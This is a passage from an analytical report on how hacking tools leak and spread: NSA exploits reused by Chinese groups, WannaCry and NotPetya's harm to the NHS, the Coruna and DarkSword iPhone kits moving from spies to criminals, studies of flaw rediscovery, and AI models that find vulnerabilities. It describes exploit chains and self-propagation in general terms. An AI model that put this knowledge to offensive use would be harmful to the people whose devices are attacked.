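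APT31 must have had the NSA's program files, in both 32-bit and 64-bit versions, because a recording of network traffic would not explain so close a copy. Itkin and Cohen suggest that the group could have captured the files when the NSA attacked a Chinese computer, found them on a third party's network that both the NSA and APT31 had entered, or stolen them from machines the NSA used for its operations.

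The first two routes require no theft from the agency. To use an exploit, the NSA has to send it to someone else's computer, and a capable target may record it. The controls that failed at the CIA and Trenchant would not have prevented this. Serving an AI model does not expose its weights in this way, so an outside rival would have to copy the model's abilities from its outputs.

Researchers took years to recognise either copy. Symantec published its findings three years after Buckeye's first known attack, and Itkin and Cohen published theirs more than six years after APT31 built the core of Jian. Both discoveries also depended on the Shadow Brokers having published the originals. Without the NSA's files to compare, Jian would still look like a Chinese invention. Code comparison therefore cannot reveal copies of tools that never leaked, and more careful developers would have changed the window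 name and the print job number. There are at least two cases of copying, but the total is unknown.

### A patch one month before publication

On 8 January 2017 the Shadow Brokers published a list of files showing that they had the NSA's Windows exploits, but they did not publish the exploits themselves. Microsoft normally issues patches every month, but it cancelled February's and merged them with March's. On 14 March it released update MS17-010, which fixed the flaws behind the NSA exploits EternalBlue, EternalChampion, EternalRomance and EternalSynergy. Buckeye had partly copied the last two.

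Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) noted that Microsoft thanked many people for reporting flaws that month but named nobody for the ones in the leak. This suggests, but does not prove, that the NSA saw the January list and warned Microsoft.

*Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirms that the Shadow Brokers published the exploits and DoublePulsar on 14 April. The same day, Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) listed nine of the exploits as already patched, some years earlier, and said three more did not work on any version Microsoft still supported. It did not mention EpMo. Itkin and Cohen found that Microsoft fixed that flaw on 9 May, 25 days after publication, apparently without announcing it.

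EternalBlue was no longer a zero-day when criminals got hold of it, but it still worked on any vulnerable machine that lacked the March update.

### Counting infected machines

A computer infected with DoublePulsar responds to a certain network message in a recognisable way (The Register, 2017). Researchers could therefore count infected computers by sending the message to millions of addresses, without breaking into any of them. Several people did so within ten days.

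| Date in April 2017 | Who scanned | Machines with DoublePulsar |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Below0Day | 30,626 |
| 20 | Dan Tentler | 15,196 |
| By 21 | Robert Graham | about 41,000 |
| 21 | Below0Day | 56,586 |
| 21 | BinaryEdge | 106,410 |
| 23 | Dan Tentler | about 143,000 |
| 23 | BinaryEdge | 164,715 |
| 24 | BinaryEdge | 183,107 |

*DoublePulsar Global Implants* (2017), by the security-testing company Below0Day, is the most transparent of these counts because it describes its method. The company first searched the whole internet for computers that accepted connections to the Windows file-sharing service, which took more than 11 hours and found about 5.5 million. It then checked each one for the DoublePulsar backdoor. About 0.6% had it on 18 April, and 1.1% of a slightly smaller total had it three days later.

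The later figures, which come mostly from SC Media's *DoublePulsar malware spreading rapidly in the wild following Shadow Brokers dump* and Computing's *'Beautiful' NSA hacking tool DoublePulsar infects almost 200,000 Windows PCs*, differ widely from some of the others. On 21 April BinaryEdge, a Swiss security company, counted nearly twice as many infections as Below0Day. Microsoft told reporters that it doubted the numbers and was investigating.

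The evidence that infections rose is stronger than the evidence for any single total. Each scanner that published more than one count found more infections the second time, and errors in a scanner's method probably affected its counts in similar ways. Below0Day's count grew by 85% in three days and BinaryEdge's by 72%. It is reasonable to conclude that tens of thousands of machines, and perhaps more than 100,000, had the backdoor within a week of the tools' publication.

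The percentages from these scans are as easy to misread as the totals. Below0Day counted millions of computers that accepted a file-sharing connection, whether or not they had been patched, but SC Media described them as vulnerable. Tentler, who runs a security firm, found the backdoor on about 3% of machines that accepted such a connection and, in a later scan, on about 25% of those he considered vulnerable. The second figure is much higher mainly because he was dividing by a smaller number.

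A scan of the internet also misses any infected computer behind a firewall, including most machines inside companies, and it cannot show who installed a backdoor or what they did with it. Nobody had scanned for DoublePulsar before 14 April, because only a few intelligence services knew what to look for, so some of the first 30,626 infections could in principle date from before then. SC Media thought it very unlikely that the NSA was responsible for so many, and reported that members of criminal forums were sharing the leaked tools and tutorials on using them.

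### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, 28 days after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a program called WannaCry used it to spread rapidly between Windows computers, including some in hospitals. WannaCry encrypted the files on each computer and demanded a ransom in bitcoin to restore them. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack.

EternalBlue needed no action from the victim because it attacked the Windows file-sharing service, which listens for connections from other computers. Many other exploits work only if the victim opens a file or visits a web page. Offices run the file-sharing service on many machines that can all connect to one another. A successful attack also gave enough control over a machine to install new software on it.

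WannaCry automated this process. *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (2022) describes how the program looked for vulnerable computers on the local network and at random addresses on the internet. It used EternalBlue to get in and DoublePulsar to install and start a copy of itself. Each copy then did the same, so the number of attacking computers grew without anyone having to choose targets. An intelligence agency would rarely want a tool to spread this way, because it makes an operation conspicuous.

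Counts of the affected computers vary here too. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reported more than 200,000 in at least 100 countries in its *Investigation* (2017). *Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports over 300,000 in 150 countries within hours.

WannaCry would have done more harm without what amounted to an off switch in its code. Before encrypting anything, the program tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, registered the address on the evening of 12 May, and new infections stopped locking victims' files. Attackers flooded the address with traffic in the following days, but by then Hutchins had given defenders time to install the patch.

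### The NHS

The best-documented victim is England's National Health Service (NHS), because the National Audit Office investigated the attack. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 of them out of some devices. The other 46 shut down systems as a precaution or depended on data from an infected trust. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Five hospitals had to divert ambulances, and staff at some trusts went back to pen and paper.

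NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments, including operations, but did not count follow-up appointments. It estimated the total at 19,494 by assuming the usual ratio of follow-ups to first appointments. At least 139 of the cancellations were urgent referrals for possible cancer. These figures rely on what hospitals reported during an emergency, so they are probably too low.

NHS Digital, the health service's technology arm, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to install the March patch. The Department of Health had no formal way of knowing whether they did. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed, but it had no power to make them fix the problems it found.

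Most of the infected NHS machines used Windows 7, for which a patch had been available for 59 days. Many people blamed Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting, but it ran on only about 5% of NHS machines. Hospitals could not update certain scanners themselves and depended on manufacturers whose support was often poor. But the National Audit Office found that trusts could have kept WannaCry out by managing their firewalls properly, even without the patch.

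Chance also affected which trusts WannaCry infected. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in the north of England, the Midlands or the east. NHS England thought this was because WannaCry had reached those regions earlier in the day, before Hutchins registered the web address, and not because their security was worse.

### What WannaCry cost

The Department of Health estimated that WannaCry cost the NHS £92 million. About £19 million of this was for lost services, and nearly all of the remaining £73 million was for restoring computers and data afterwards. Digital Health (2018) reported that the department admitted nobody had systematically collected data on recovery costs or disruption to patients. Members of Parliament had pressed for a number, so the department had to produce one from assumptions.

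Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, instead used hospital records to compare activity at infected and uninfected hospitals during the week of the attack and the surrounding weeks. Infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients per day and cancelled around 13,500 more outpatient appointments over the week. The researchers valued the lost activity at £5.9 million, with a 95% confidence interval from £3.6 million to £8.2 million. If WannaCry had hit every trust as hard, the figure would have been about £35 million.

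The department's estimate of £19 million for lost services is about three times as high because the department assumed the attack disrupted 1% of everything the NHS does, including family doctors' work, which Ghafur and colleagues left out. Their figure is more trustworthy for hospitals because they measured what happened. It excludes the cost of repairing computers, which the department thought was much larger.

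Ghafur and colleagues also found no increase in deaths in emergency departments during the WannaCry attack. They call deaths a crude measure of harm, since counting them would miss patients whose cancer treatment started late or whose condition got worse while waiting.

Estimates for the whole world are much weaker. *Software is infrastructure* gives about $4 billion, which it calls conservative. Itkin and Cohen write of hundreds of millions of dollars, and Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) says billions. None shows a calculation. Four billion dollars across 300,000 computers is about $13,000 each, which is high for a desktop and low for a machine that runs a factory. The NHS could not work out its own costs under pressure from Parliament, so probably nobody has added up those of private companies in 150 countries.

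Working out how much damage the leak caused would take more than an accurate total. It would also require knowing what the attackers would have done without EternalBlue. They might have worked out their own exploit from the March patch, or used a different flaw and infected fewer machines. The Shadow Brokers spared them that work by giving them a reliable exploit and a backdoor to go with it while a great many computers were still unpatched.

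### NotPetya

NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017, 74 days after publication. It looked like Petya, an existing ransomware program, but *Software is infrastructure* describes it as a wiper, a program that destroys data beyond recovery. It was meant to damage and disrupt the Ukrainian state, but it also spread to companies far outside Ukraine. The American and British governments later attributed it to Russia's armed forces.

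NotPetya used EternalBlue but did not depend on it. It also collected user names and passwords from each infected computer and tried them on others. If an administrator had recently logged in to an infected machine, those credentials could give it access to much of the company's network, including fully patched computers. One unpatched machine could therefore put hundreds of patched ones at risk, so the March update protected against NotPetya much less reliably than it had against WannaCry.

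Axios says NotPetya caused billions of dollars of damage, again without giving a basis for the figure. Only part of that damage can be attributed to the leak. NotPetya would have spread through many networks using stolen passwords, even without the NSA's code, and no published estimate separates the machines it reached through EternalBlue from those it reached by logging in. Adding all of NotPetya's damage to WannaCry's therefore overstates the damage known to have resulted from the Shadow Brokers' leak.

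### The machines that stayed unpatched

The March patch prevented WannaCry from using EternalBlue against computers that had it, but people installed it slowly. By the evening of 14 May, two months after the patch came out and two days into a national emergency, 44% of England's family doctors' practices had applied the necessary updates. Just after the attack, Microsoft also took the unusual step of issuing a patch for Windows XP.

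Infections continued after the news coverage faded. Between 15 May and the middle of September, the NHS identified 92 more organisations whose computers were trying to contact WannaCry's web address. Some of these attempts probably came from security staff running checks. Others would have come from new infections that did no damage only because the address now responded.

"This is going to be on networks for years to come," Sean Dillon, the first analyst to take apart a DoublePulsar payload, told Threatpost for *NSA's DoublePulsar Kernel Exploit In Use Internet-Wide* in April 2017. He based his forecast on a similar Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2008 and that he still found "everywhere". The Shadow Brokers' release also included an NSA exploit for that older flaw, which still had targets more than eight years after the patch.

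His forecast held for at least the next few years. In February 2020, nearly three years after publication, the security company Rapid7 (2020) was still scanning the internet for DoublePulsar and watching decoy computers for attempts to use it. That month one of its researchers, William Vu, released a module for communicating with the backdoor through Metasploit, a free toolkit that both security testers and criminals use.

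## Threat tracking: how iPhone exploit kits spread in 2025 and 2026

The Shadow Brokers released the NSA's tools to everyone at once. In 2025, two sets of iPhone hacking tools spread more quietly, turning up first with spies and then with thieves who had no obvious connection to them. Security companies followed the tools by collecting attack code from hacked websites and grouping attacks that shared code or servers. This tracking can show that two groups used the same tool and when a company first saw each group use it, but it rarely shows when a group acquired the tool, from whom or at what price.

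### How an iPhone exploit kit works

An iPhone has several layers of defence against a malicious web page, so an attacker needs a chain of exploits. The first runs the attacker's code inside the browser. Others bypass the check Apple's processors make on where a program jumps next, break out of the sandbox that separates the browser from the rest of the phone, and take control of the kernel, the core of the operating system. An exploit kit packages one or more chains and picks the exploits that fit each device visiting a web page, without the owner having to download anything.

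Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit with 23 exploits in five complete chains. The exploits target iPhones running iOS 13.0 (September 2019) through 17.2.1 (December 2023). The kit stops if the phone is in Lockdown Mode, Apple's optional high-security setting, or the user is browsing privately.

### Coruna's three known users

Google's team first caught part of Coruna in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it. The team named neither the customer nor the company. The opening exploit attacked a flaw that Apple had patched on 22 January 2024, so it worked only on phones that had gone more than a year without the patch. Someone had already used the same flaw as a zero-day, so Coruna may have had earlier, unidentified users.

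In summer 2025, the same code appeared on many Ukrainian websites, from online shops to sellers of industrial equipment. A suspected Russian espionage group, which Google calls UNC6353, had hidden a link to the kit in the pages. The kit delivered exploits only to selected iPhone users in one area. Google's team recovered several of the initial exploits before the server shut down, and worked with Ukraine's cyber emergency team to clean up the sites.

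By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put the whole kit on a very large set of fake finance websites. Pop-ups urged visitors to return on an iPhone, and the sites attacked any vulnerable iPhone, wherever its owner was. The criminals' software searched notes for terms such as "backup phrase" and "bank account", read QR codes in stored images, and had modules for stealing from 18 cryptocurrency apps. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) reports that the phone-security company iVerify called the campaign the first known mass attack on iPhones.

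Coruna was first seen with the surveillance customer, then with the Russian group about four to six months later, and with the criminals roughly as long after that. That makes about ten months between the sightings of targeted spying and of indiscriminate theft. The hand-overs could have happened much earlier. The criminals, for example, might have had the kit for months before Google's team noticed their websites.

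Google Threat Intelligence Group says how Coruna spread is "unclear" but suggests there is an active market for second-hand exploits. The Williams case supports the idea of such a market, since his buyer, Operation Zero, resold exploits. Nobody has published evidence of a contract or payment for Coruna itself.

On at least one site, the criminals mistakenly used a debug version of the kit, which developers keep for testing. It left the exploits and their internal code names readable, which is how Google's team learned the name Coruna. The mistake also narrows down a little how the criminals could have got the kit. A group that had only recorded someone else's attack, as Buckeye probably did with the NSA's tools, would normally have had the scrambled version that victims receive. More likely, somebody along the way had a copy that came from the developers.

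### Who built it

The exploits contain extensive notes in native English, but the software that steals cryptocurrency logs its activity in Chinese. Some of that software's comments look as if a language model wrote them. The thieves evidently added their own software to exploits that other people had written.

The best technical evidence about those people comes from an earlier spying campaign, Operation Triangulation. Kaspersky disclosed it in June 2023 after noticing odd traffic from iPhones on its own office Wi-Fi. The attackers had targeted dozens of its employees. Coruna exploits two of the same flaws, and some observers quickly concluded that the same developers had made both. Kaspersky at first rejected this, according to The Register's *Kaspersky dismisses claims Coruna iPhone exploit kit is connected to NSA-linked operation*. Its objection was reasonable because details of both flaws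 had been public for years and other researchers had written exploits for them without seeing the original code.

Kaspersky then downloaded Coruna from some of the criminals' links that still worked, and changed its mind. Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026) reports that one of the kit's five kernel exploits is an updated version of the one from Triangulation. The other four share its underlying code, and the developers wrote two of them after Kaspersky had exposed the campaign. The updated exploit checks for iOS 17.2 and for Apple processors released in late 2023, although Apple had fixed the flaws it needs in a test version of iOS 16.5. These checks do nothing useful in that exploit, but they make sense if the developers kept one body of source code for all five and rebuilt the old exploit along with the new ones.

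Kaspersky (2026) is now confident that the same author wrote the kernel exploits in both campaigns, though it does not name that author. The company is Russian and was a target, so it has an interest in the question. However, it reached this conclusion against its earlier position and described the code in enough detail for others to check, so the shared authorship is about as well established as code comparison allows.

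Testimony, rather than code, links Coruna to Trenchant. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report in which two former employees of L3Harris, Trenchant's parent, said that Trenchant had developed Coruna at least in part. They spoke anonymously because they had no permission to discuss their work. Separately, iVerify's co-founder Rocky Cole told Wired that the kit resembled modules that others had publicly attributed to the US government. Schneier on Security calls Coruna "definitely of US origin", but two anonymous sources and a resemblance don't justify that certainty. Still, both former employees knew the company's iPhone tools, and their account fits the English notes and the professional quality of the code. An American origin is likely, and Trenchant is the best-supported candidate.

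It is much less clear that Williams was the source. Schneier on Security repeats speculation that he was, and the dates fit. The newest iOS version that Coruna attacks came out in December 2023, in the middle of his thefts, and a suspected Russian group had the kit by summer 2025. *US Defense Contractor Boss Sold Zero Days to Russia* (Jennings, 2025) reports that Williams admitted to selling iPhone flaws, but prosecutors have never identified the eight items. He sold components under separate contracts, whereas Coruna is an integrated kit. Anyone who names Williams as the source must also explain why the earliest known user was a surveillance company's customer. Operation Zero could have sold the kit to that company, or the company could have obtained it some other way, perhaps lawfully.

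### DarkSword

Google's team described a second kit, DarkSword, on 18 March 2026, two weeks after it published its work on Coruna. DarkSword combines six flaws to attack iOS 18.4 to 18.7, and its users were exploiting three of them before Apple had a patch. That made it more valuable than Coruna, which nobody has been seen using on an up-to-date phone.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) traces it to several users within about three months:

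| First seen | User | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Early November 2025 | An unidentified group, UNC6748 | People in Saudi Arabia, through a fake Snapchat site |
| Late November 2025 | PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company, or a customer | People in Turkey |
| December 2025 or earlier | UNC6353, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna | Visitors to hacked Ukrainian websites |
| January 2026 | Another PARS Defense customer | People in Malaysia |

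The kit's users all adapted nearly the same loader, the part that fetches the exploits. PARS Defense added encryption. UNC6748's copy had errors that could send a phone the wrong exploit. The copy on the Ukrainian websites did not support iOS 18.7, although UNC6748 and PARS Defense had versions that did. It also contained a Russian comment that reads roughly "if uid is still needed, just install it", written by someone apparently unsure what one of the kit's settings did. Google's team concluded that the users had started from the same developers' code and changed it to suit themselves.

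Nobody has publicly identified those developers. DarkSword may have been a commercial product from the start, in which case several customers have it because they bought it, not because it leaked. It is better evidence about how exploits spread when a supplier sells them than about how governments lose them.

Google's team had reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025, and Apple had patched all six before the March disclosure. Within a week of that disclosure, a newer version of DarkSword appeared on GitHub, a public code-sharing site (Pogorelec, 2026, *An Instagram ad was all it took*), so criminals no longer needed a supplier.

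### Counting DarkSword's operators

Censys' *What Is DarkSword?* counts at least seven, and probably eight, unrelated operators of the kit. Some of them may have had it before the GitHub leak, since Google's team had already seen at least three separate users. Censys scans the internet for web pages that match known parts of the kit byte for byte. On 30 July 2026, its DarkSword label covered 27 servers and 180 websites.

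In April Censys had also tried to fetch the kit's files from 100 websites. The programs that steal passwords and iCloud data were identical wherever they appeared, while the loader had 14 versions. This is consistent with people taking the leaked kit and changing only the parts that depend on the victim's version of iOS. Almost half of the sites served none of the known exploit files, either because they were only a front or because Censys could not reach the files at the time.

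The number of websites is a poor guide to the number of attackers, because one Chinese-speaking operator ran well over a hundred of them. It is an even poorer guide to the number of victims. Censys considers its count a minimum, since operators abandon servers within days and new ones can go unlabelled for a while. Of seven servers showing the same login page on 30 July, five had not shown it a week earlier. Another server, in Singapore, had control panels for both Coruna and DarkSword until it disappeared from the scans.

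State-linked use continued alongside criminal use. Ukraine's communications security agency reported in September that hackers were using DarkSword through compromised news and government websites (Antoniuk, 2026, *Mobile malware warning from Ukrainian researchers includes iPhone exploit kit*).

### How many iPhones?

In its November 2026 annual report, iVerify found signs of spyware in nearly one in 900 consumer scans, Pogorelec reports. *Шпионское ПО для iPhone больше не для шпионов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article on the same subject, attributes three-quarters of infections to ordinary criminals. Neither figure can be generalized to all iPhones. People who scan their phones for spyware are more likely than most to suspect an infection, although they may also be more careful about updates. One owner can also run many scans, so the share of scans with signs of spyware may differ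 from the share of phones.

An earlier iVerify exercise shows how much the infection rate depends on who is scanned. TechRadar's *Pegasus spyware is still targeting top business leaders* reported seven infections with Pegasus, a commercial spyware program, among 2,500 volunteers. That is one in 357, more than twice the new rate, even though the earlier exercise counted only Pegasus and came before criminals had Coruna or DarkSword. The new rate is probably lower because a different mix of people was scanning, not because spyware became rarer.

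iVerify also sells detection software, and its *Coruna* page offers organisations a free trial. Google, Kaspersky, Censys and the advertising-security firm Confiant sell security products or services too, so most of the evidence on these kits comes from firms that gain customers when people worry about the kits. This is more reason to doubt how the firms describe the threat than to doubt their code samples, which competitors can examine.

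Roshan and Stein (2026), researchers at Confiant, describe in *MoldyRoost* an operation that buys ads through automated exchanges and sends anyone who taps one to a page that attacks the phone as it loads. Between 12 May and 17 November 2026, they linked it to more than 480 ad domains targeting people in over 47 countries. The operators hide the malicious pages from reviewers and credit each stolen cryptocurrency wallet to the sales channel that brought in the victim. In mid-November, one of the operation's servers exposed its source code, which confirmed much of what the researchers had inferred.

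Confiant counted domains that it could link together, so its total would not include separate gangs using the same kits. For example, in an attack on 16 November, hijacked scripts on the websites of 178 organisations also served Coruna and DarkSword to iPhones. The total also does not measure how many people tapped an ad on a vulnerable phone.

Traffic figures are even easier to misread. Pogorelec describes DeadTag, an operation that bought expired web addresses that online shops and other sites were still loading code from. Those sites received an estimated 135 million visits a month, and one group that bought traffic from DeadTag used it to deliver both kits. Only some visitors went to malicious pages, and fewer still had a vulnerable iPhone. The researchers did not say how many phones were infected.

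On 30 November, WhatsApp said that it would log out users whose phones showed signs of compromise and make them update iOS before they could return. Over the following weeks, it would require the same of everyone with a vulnerable version. This was the most persuasive sign that the problem had become large, because WhatsApp does not sell phone security and has little to gain from locking people out. It presumably had evidence of serious harm, but it published no count and did not name the malware. The Hacker News inferred in *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026) that Coruna and DarkSword were probably involved. A few days before WhatsApp's announcement, Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, had warned of iPhone hacking "on a massive scale", also without figures.

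The counts support only the conclusion that by autumn 2026 criminals were attacking iPhones in many countries with tools that only well-funded spies had previously used. Nobody outside Apple knows whether there were thousands of victims or millions, and Apple may not know either.

### Private hand-overs and public dumps

| Tools | How they spread | Time to wide use | State of the patches |
|---|---|---|---|
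| NSA exploits for Windows | Public release in April 2017 | 28 days from release to WannaCry | Microsoft had patched EternalBlue's flaw a month before the release |
| Coruna | Private hand-overs | About 10 months from first sighting to mass theft | Apple had patched the opening flaw more than a year before the first sighting |
| DarkSword | Several private users, then GitHub in March 2026 | Six weeks at most from GitHub to dozens of websites | Apple had patched all six flaws before the GitHub release |

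The publicly released code was in wide use within weeks, while Coruna took most of a year to spread widely. This is probably partly because buyers have a reason to keep an exploit from competitors and to use it sparingly so that researchers do not find it. Anyone can take code from GitHub for free, and the original owner cannot control how conspicuously they use it.

The difference is smaller than the table suggests. The table times Coruna from when Google's team first saw it, but the NSA's tools from when they became public. Two Chinese groups had used or rebuilt NSA exploits long before that, so those tools also had a period of private use. The criminals with iPhone kits also had to buy advertising or hijack websites to reach victims, whereas WannaCry spread by itself.

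Coruna's opening exploit had been patched for almost two years when the criminals used it, but enough people still had old phones or had put off updates to make the attack worthwhile. An exploit can lose most of its value to an intelligence agency and still be worth a good deal to a criminal. A spy who wants a particular minister's messages needs an exploit that works on that minister's phone, while a thief can attack many phones and steal from any that are vulnerable.

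Much of a kit can also be reused after Apple fixes the flaws it exploits. Coruna's developers, for example, built new kernel exploits on the Triangulation code. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that several groups now have Coruna's advanced techniques and can combine them with newly discovered flaws. Someone with both a leaked kit and a stolen model such as Mythos Preview could use the model to find new flaws and replace exploits as Apple patched them.

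MoldyRoost's operators were already trying to extend the kits. The selector that Roshan and Stein found assigns every iOS version from 13.0 to 26 to one of four kits. Two of them, SilkPath and GhostWave, are meant for phones that Coruna and DarkSword cannot infect. GhostWave reuses DarkSword's loader and includes a code path for iOS 26.3, the version that fixed the last of the flaws DarkSword exploits. The exploit file for that version was missing from the exposed code, so it is unclear whether the operators had a working attack or only a placeholder.

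## Studies of rediscovery: how long a secret stays exclusive

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free encryption software that supported as much as two-thirds of web traffic in 2014. The flaw went unreported for about three years. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) recounts how a Google researcher and a Finnish security company then found it independently within days of each other. An agency secretly using Heartbleed would have lost its exclusive knowledge of the flaw that week without any theft.

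Security researchers call it rediscovery when someone independently finds a flaw that another party has kept secret. The more often this happens, the weaker the case for keeping a flaw secret, and the less a thief gains by stealing one. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often it happens and reached quite different rates.

### An exploit developer's stockpile

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the American research institute RAND, covers 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Ablon and Bogart had rare access to the records of a private group of exploit developers, which they call BUSBY. They thought the collection was fairly typical of what a sophisticated state might hold, though it leaves out an estimated 20 to 30 recent exploits that were too sensitive to include.

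Outsiders had found and disclosed the flaws behind 75 of the exploits. Another 66 were still secret, and BUSBY had disclosed eight itself. The remaining 58 attacked software that nobody still maintained, had stopped working when programmers rewrote the code for unrelated reasons, or had an uncertain status.

Ablon and Bogart estimated how long exploits last from the 127 that had a known discovery date and were either still secret or disclosed by outsiders. A quarter became public within 18 months and half within about five years. Many were still secret when the study ended, so they estimated the average life by fitting a curve that assumes a constant risk of disclosure. The result was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.4 to 8.8.

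The study's best-known figure, 5.7% a year, comes from a separate calculation. Ablon and Bogart imagined an organisation that removes dead exploits from its stockpile once a year, and worked out what share had become public since the last removal. The median across the years was 5.76%. With removals every 90 days it was 0.87%, and over the whole 14 years about 40% became public, so a rediscovery rate is hard to interpret without the period it covers.

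These results do not fit together well. A constant risk that produced an average life of 6.9 years would be about 13.5% a year, more than twice the published rate. The gap is probably partly because the yearly calculation includes exploits that stopped working after a code rewrite or had an uncertain status, while the estimate of average life leaves them out. The yearly shares also varied widely, and a median gives little weight to a few years with high rates. The best estimate for this stockpile probably lies between the two figures.

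Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raised the more basic problem that Ablon and Bogart counted only flaws that became public, while critics of government secrecy worry about adversaries who find the same flaw and keep quiet. If a foreign service had found one of BUSBY's flaws and used it in secret, the study would still have counted that flaw as unknown to others.

### Flaws that two people reported

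Herr and colleagues looked at 2,679 flaws, nearly all rated high or critical, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL. They counted 340 of the flaws (12.7%) as rediscovered, meaning that at least two separate parties had reported them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was 3.5% for OpenSSL, but that figure is based on two cases out of 57 and is probably too low. Heartbleed, for example, is missing from the count because OpenSSL credited only one of its finders.

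In the first version of the study, from July 2017, Herr and colleagues reported an overall rate that reached 19.6% in 2016. They lowered their figures in October because some duplicate reports for Chrome came from Google's own testing software finding the same flaw twice, or from one person reporting it repeatedly. The October figures are the ones to use.

The count of rediscoveries for each flaw effectively ends when the software's maker patches it, because people have little reason to report a fixed flaw. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. A flaw that an agency keeps secret gets no patch, so other people have much longer to find it. But flaws reported twice are probably easier to find, and an agency's best flaws may be harder.

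### Why the rates differ

The studies differ most over short periods. Within 90 days, outsiders had disclosed less than 1% of BUSBY's flaws, while second parties had reported 9.5% of Chrome's and 20.2% of Android's. Herr and colleagues rejected the idea that the rate could be as low as Ablon and Bogart found.

Both studies may be right about their own samples. Specialists wrote BUSBY's exploits for use in operations, and about 60% of the exploits attacked closed commercial software, mostly Microsoft's. Ablon and Bogart asked whether the public had found what this one group knew. Herr and colleagues asked whether any two finders had found the same bug, in open-source software that many people search with similar tools, often for a reward. State hacking tools resemble BUSBY's exploits more than ordinary bug reports, so Ablon and Bogart's data are the better starting point for them.

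The Shadow Brokers' release allows a small check of rediscovery rates using actual NSA tools. Somebody else had already found and used one of five serious flaws in the release, and the product's maker had patched it. That is a rediscovery rate of 20%, but Herr and colleagues warn against relying on it because nobody outside the NSA knows what share of its stock those five flaws represent.

Both studies also predate models that can search for flaws on a large scale, as Project Glasswing's members have done with Mythos Preview. Rediscovery has probably become more common, but how much more depends on how many flaws there are. If software contains enough of them, most of the flaws an agency keeps secret could be missing from even the 10,000 or so that the project had found by June.

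### What the rates mean for a stockpile

If other people rediscover a share *r* of the remaining secrets each year, then (1 − *r*)^*t* of the original secrets are still exclusive after *t* years. The half-life of a single secret, the time by which half of such secrets have been rediscovered, is ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − *r*) years.

| Rediscovered per year | Half-life of one secret | Chance of losing none of 10 in a year | Chance of losing none of 100 in a year |
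|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | 11.8 years | 56% | 0.3% |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, all software) | 5.1 years | 26% | About 1 in 800,000 |
| 20% (slightly below the Android rate) | 3.1 years | 11% | About 1 in 5 billion |

The first half-life is probably too long, since half of the BUSBY exploits in the survival estimate were public within about five years. The other two half-lives are only illustrations, because Herr and colleagues did not follow flaws that stayed secret for years. Still, the table shows why a large collection is at risk even when each secret in it is fairly safe. At the lowest rate, an agency with 100 secrets would expect to lose about six in a year.

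The last two columns assume that losing one secret does not change the odds of losing the others. This is unlikely to be true. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that when one flaw becomes public, other researchers rush to search the same code and find nearby flaws. An agency would then lose the same number of secrets on average, but there would be more years in which it loses none and some in which it loses many at once.

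### How long a model stays ahead

A rival may or may not come across a software flaw in a third party's product, but rival AI developers are deliberately trying to match the leading model, and they work from much of the same published research. A developer's lead is therefore better described by how many months its rivals trail than by a constant yearly risk of losing it.

One way to measure this lag is to count the time between a model first reaching some level of ability and another developer's model matching it. The result depends a good deal on the dates chosen, because a developer may finish a model months before announcing it, then open it only to approved users. The lag may also differ between hacking and general ability.

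OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which gives a rough estimate of how long a hacking capability stays exclusive. That is close to the six-month gap reported in April and slightly sooner than Anthropic predicted in June.

The two companies did not publish results on the same test, so it is uncertain how closely the models match. Each model wrote exploits for more than half of the Linux flaws it attempted, but the sets of flaws were different. OpenAI might also have had an equally capable model well before November and not released it. Aisle reproduced published examples with smaller models, so some of Mythos Preview's ability may never have been exclusive, although reproducing a known flaw is easier than finding it.

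For many potential thieves, the more important date is when a developer publishes the weights of a comparable model, because they then have no need to steal one. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber, so its release did little for a criminal group that has no AI laboratory. Until a comparable open-weight model appears, such a group would have to steal a copy or get past a company's access controls. The wait could be longer than seven months, though distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, can shorten it.

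### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies made their discoveries in recent months while testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

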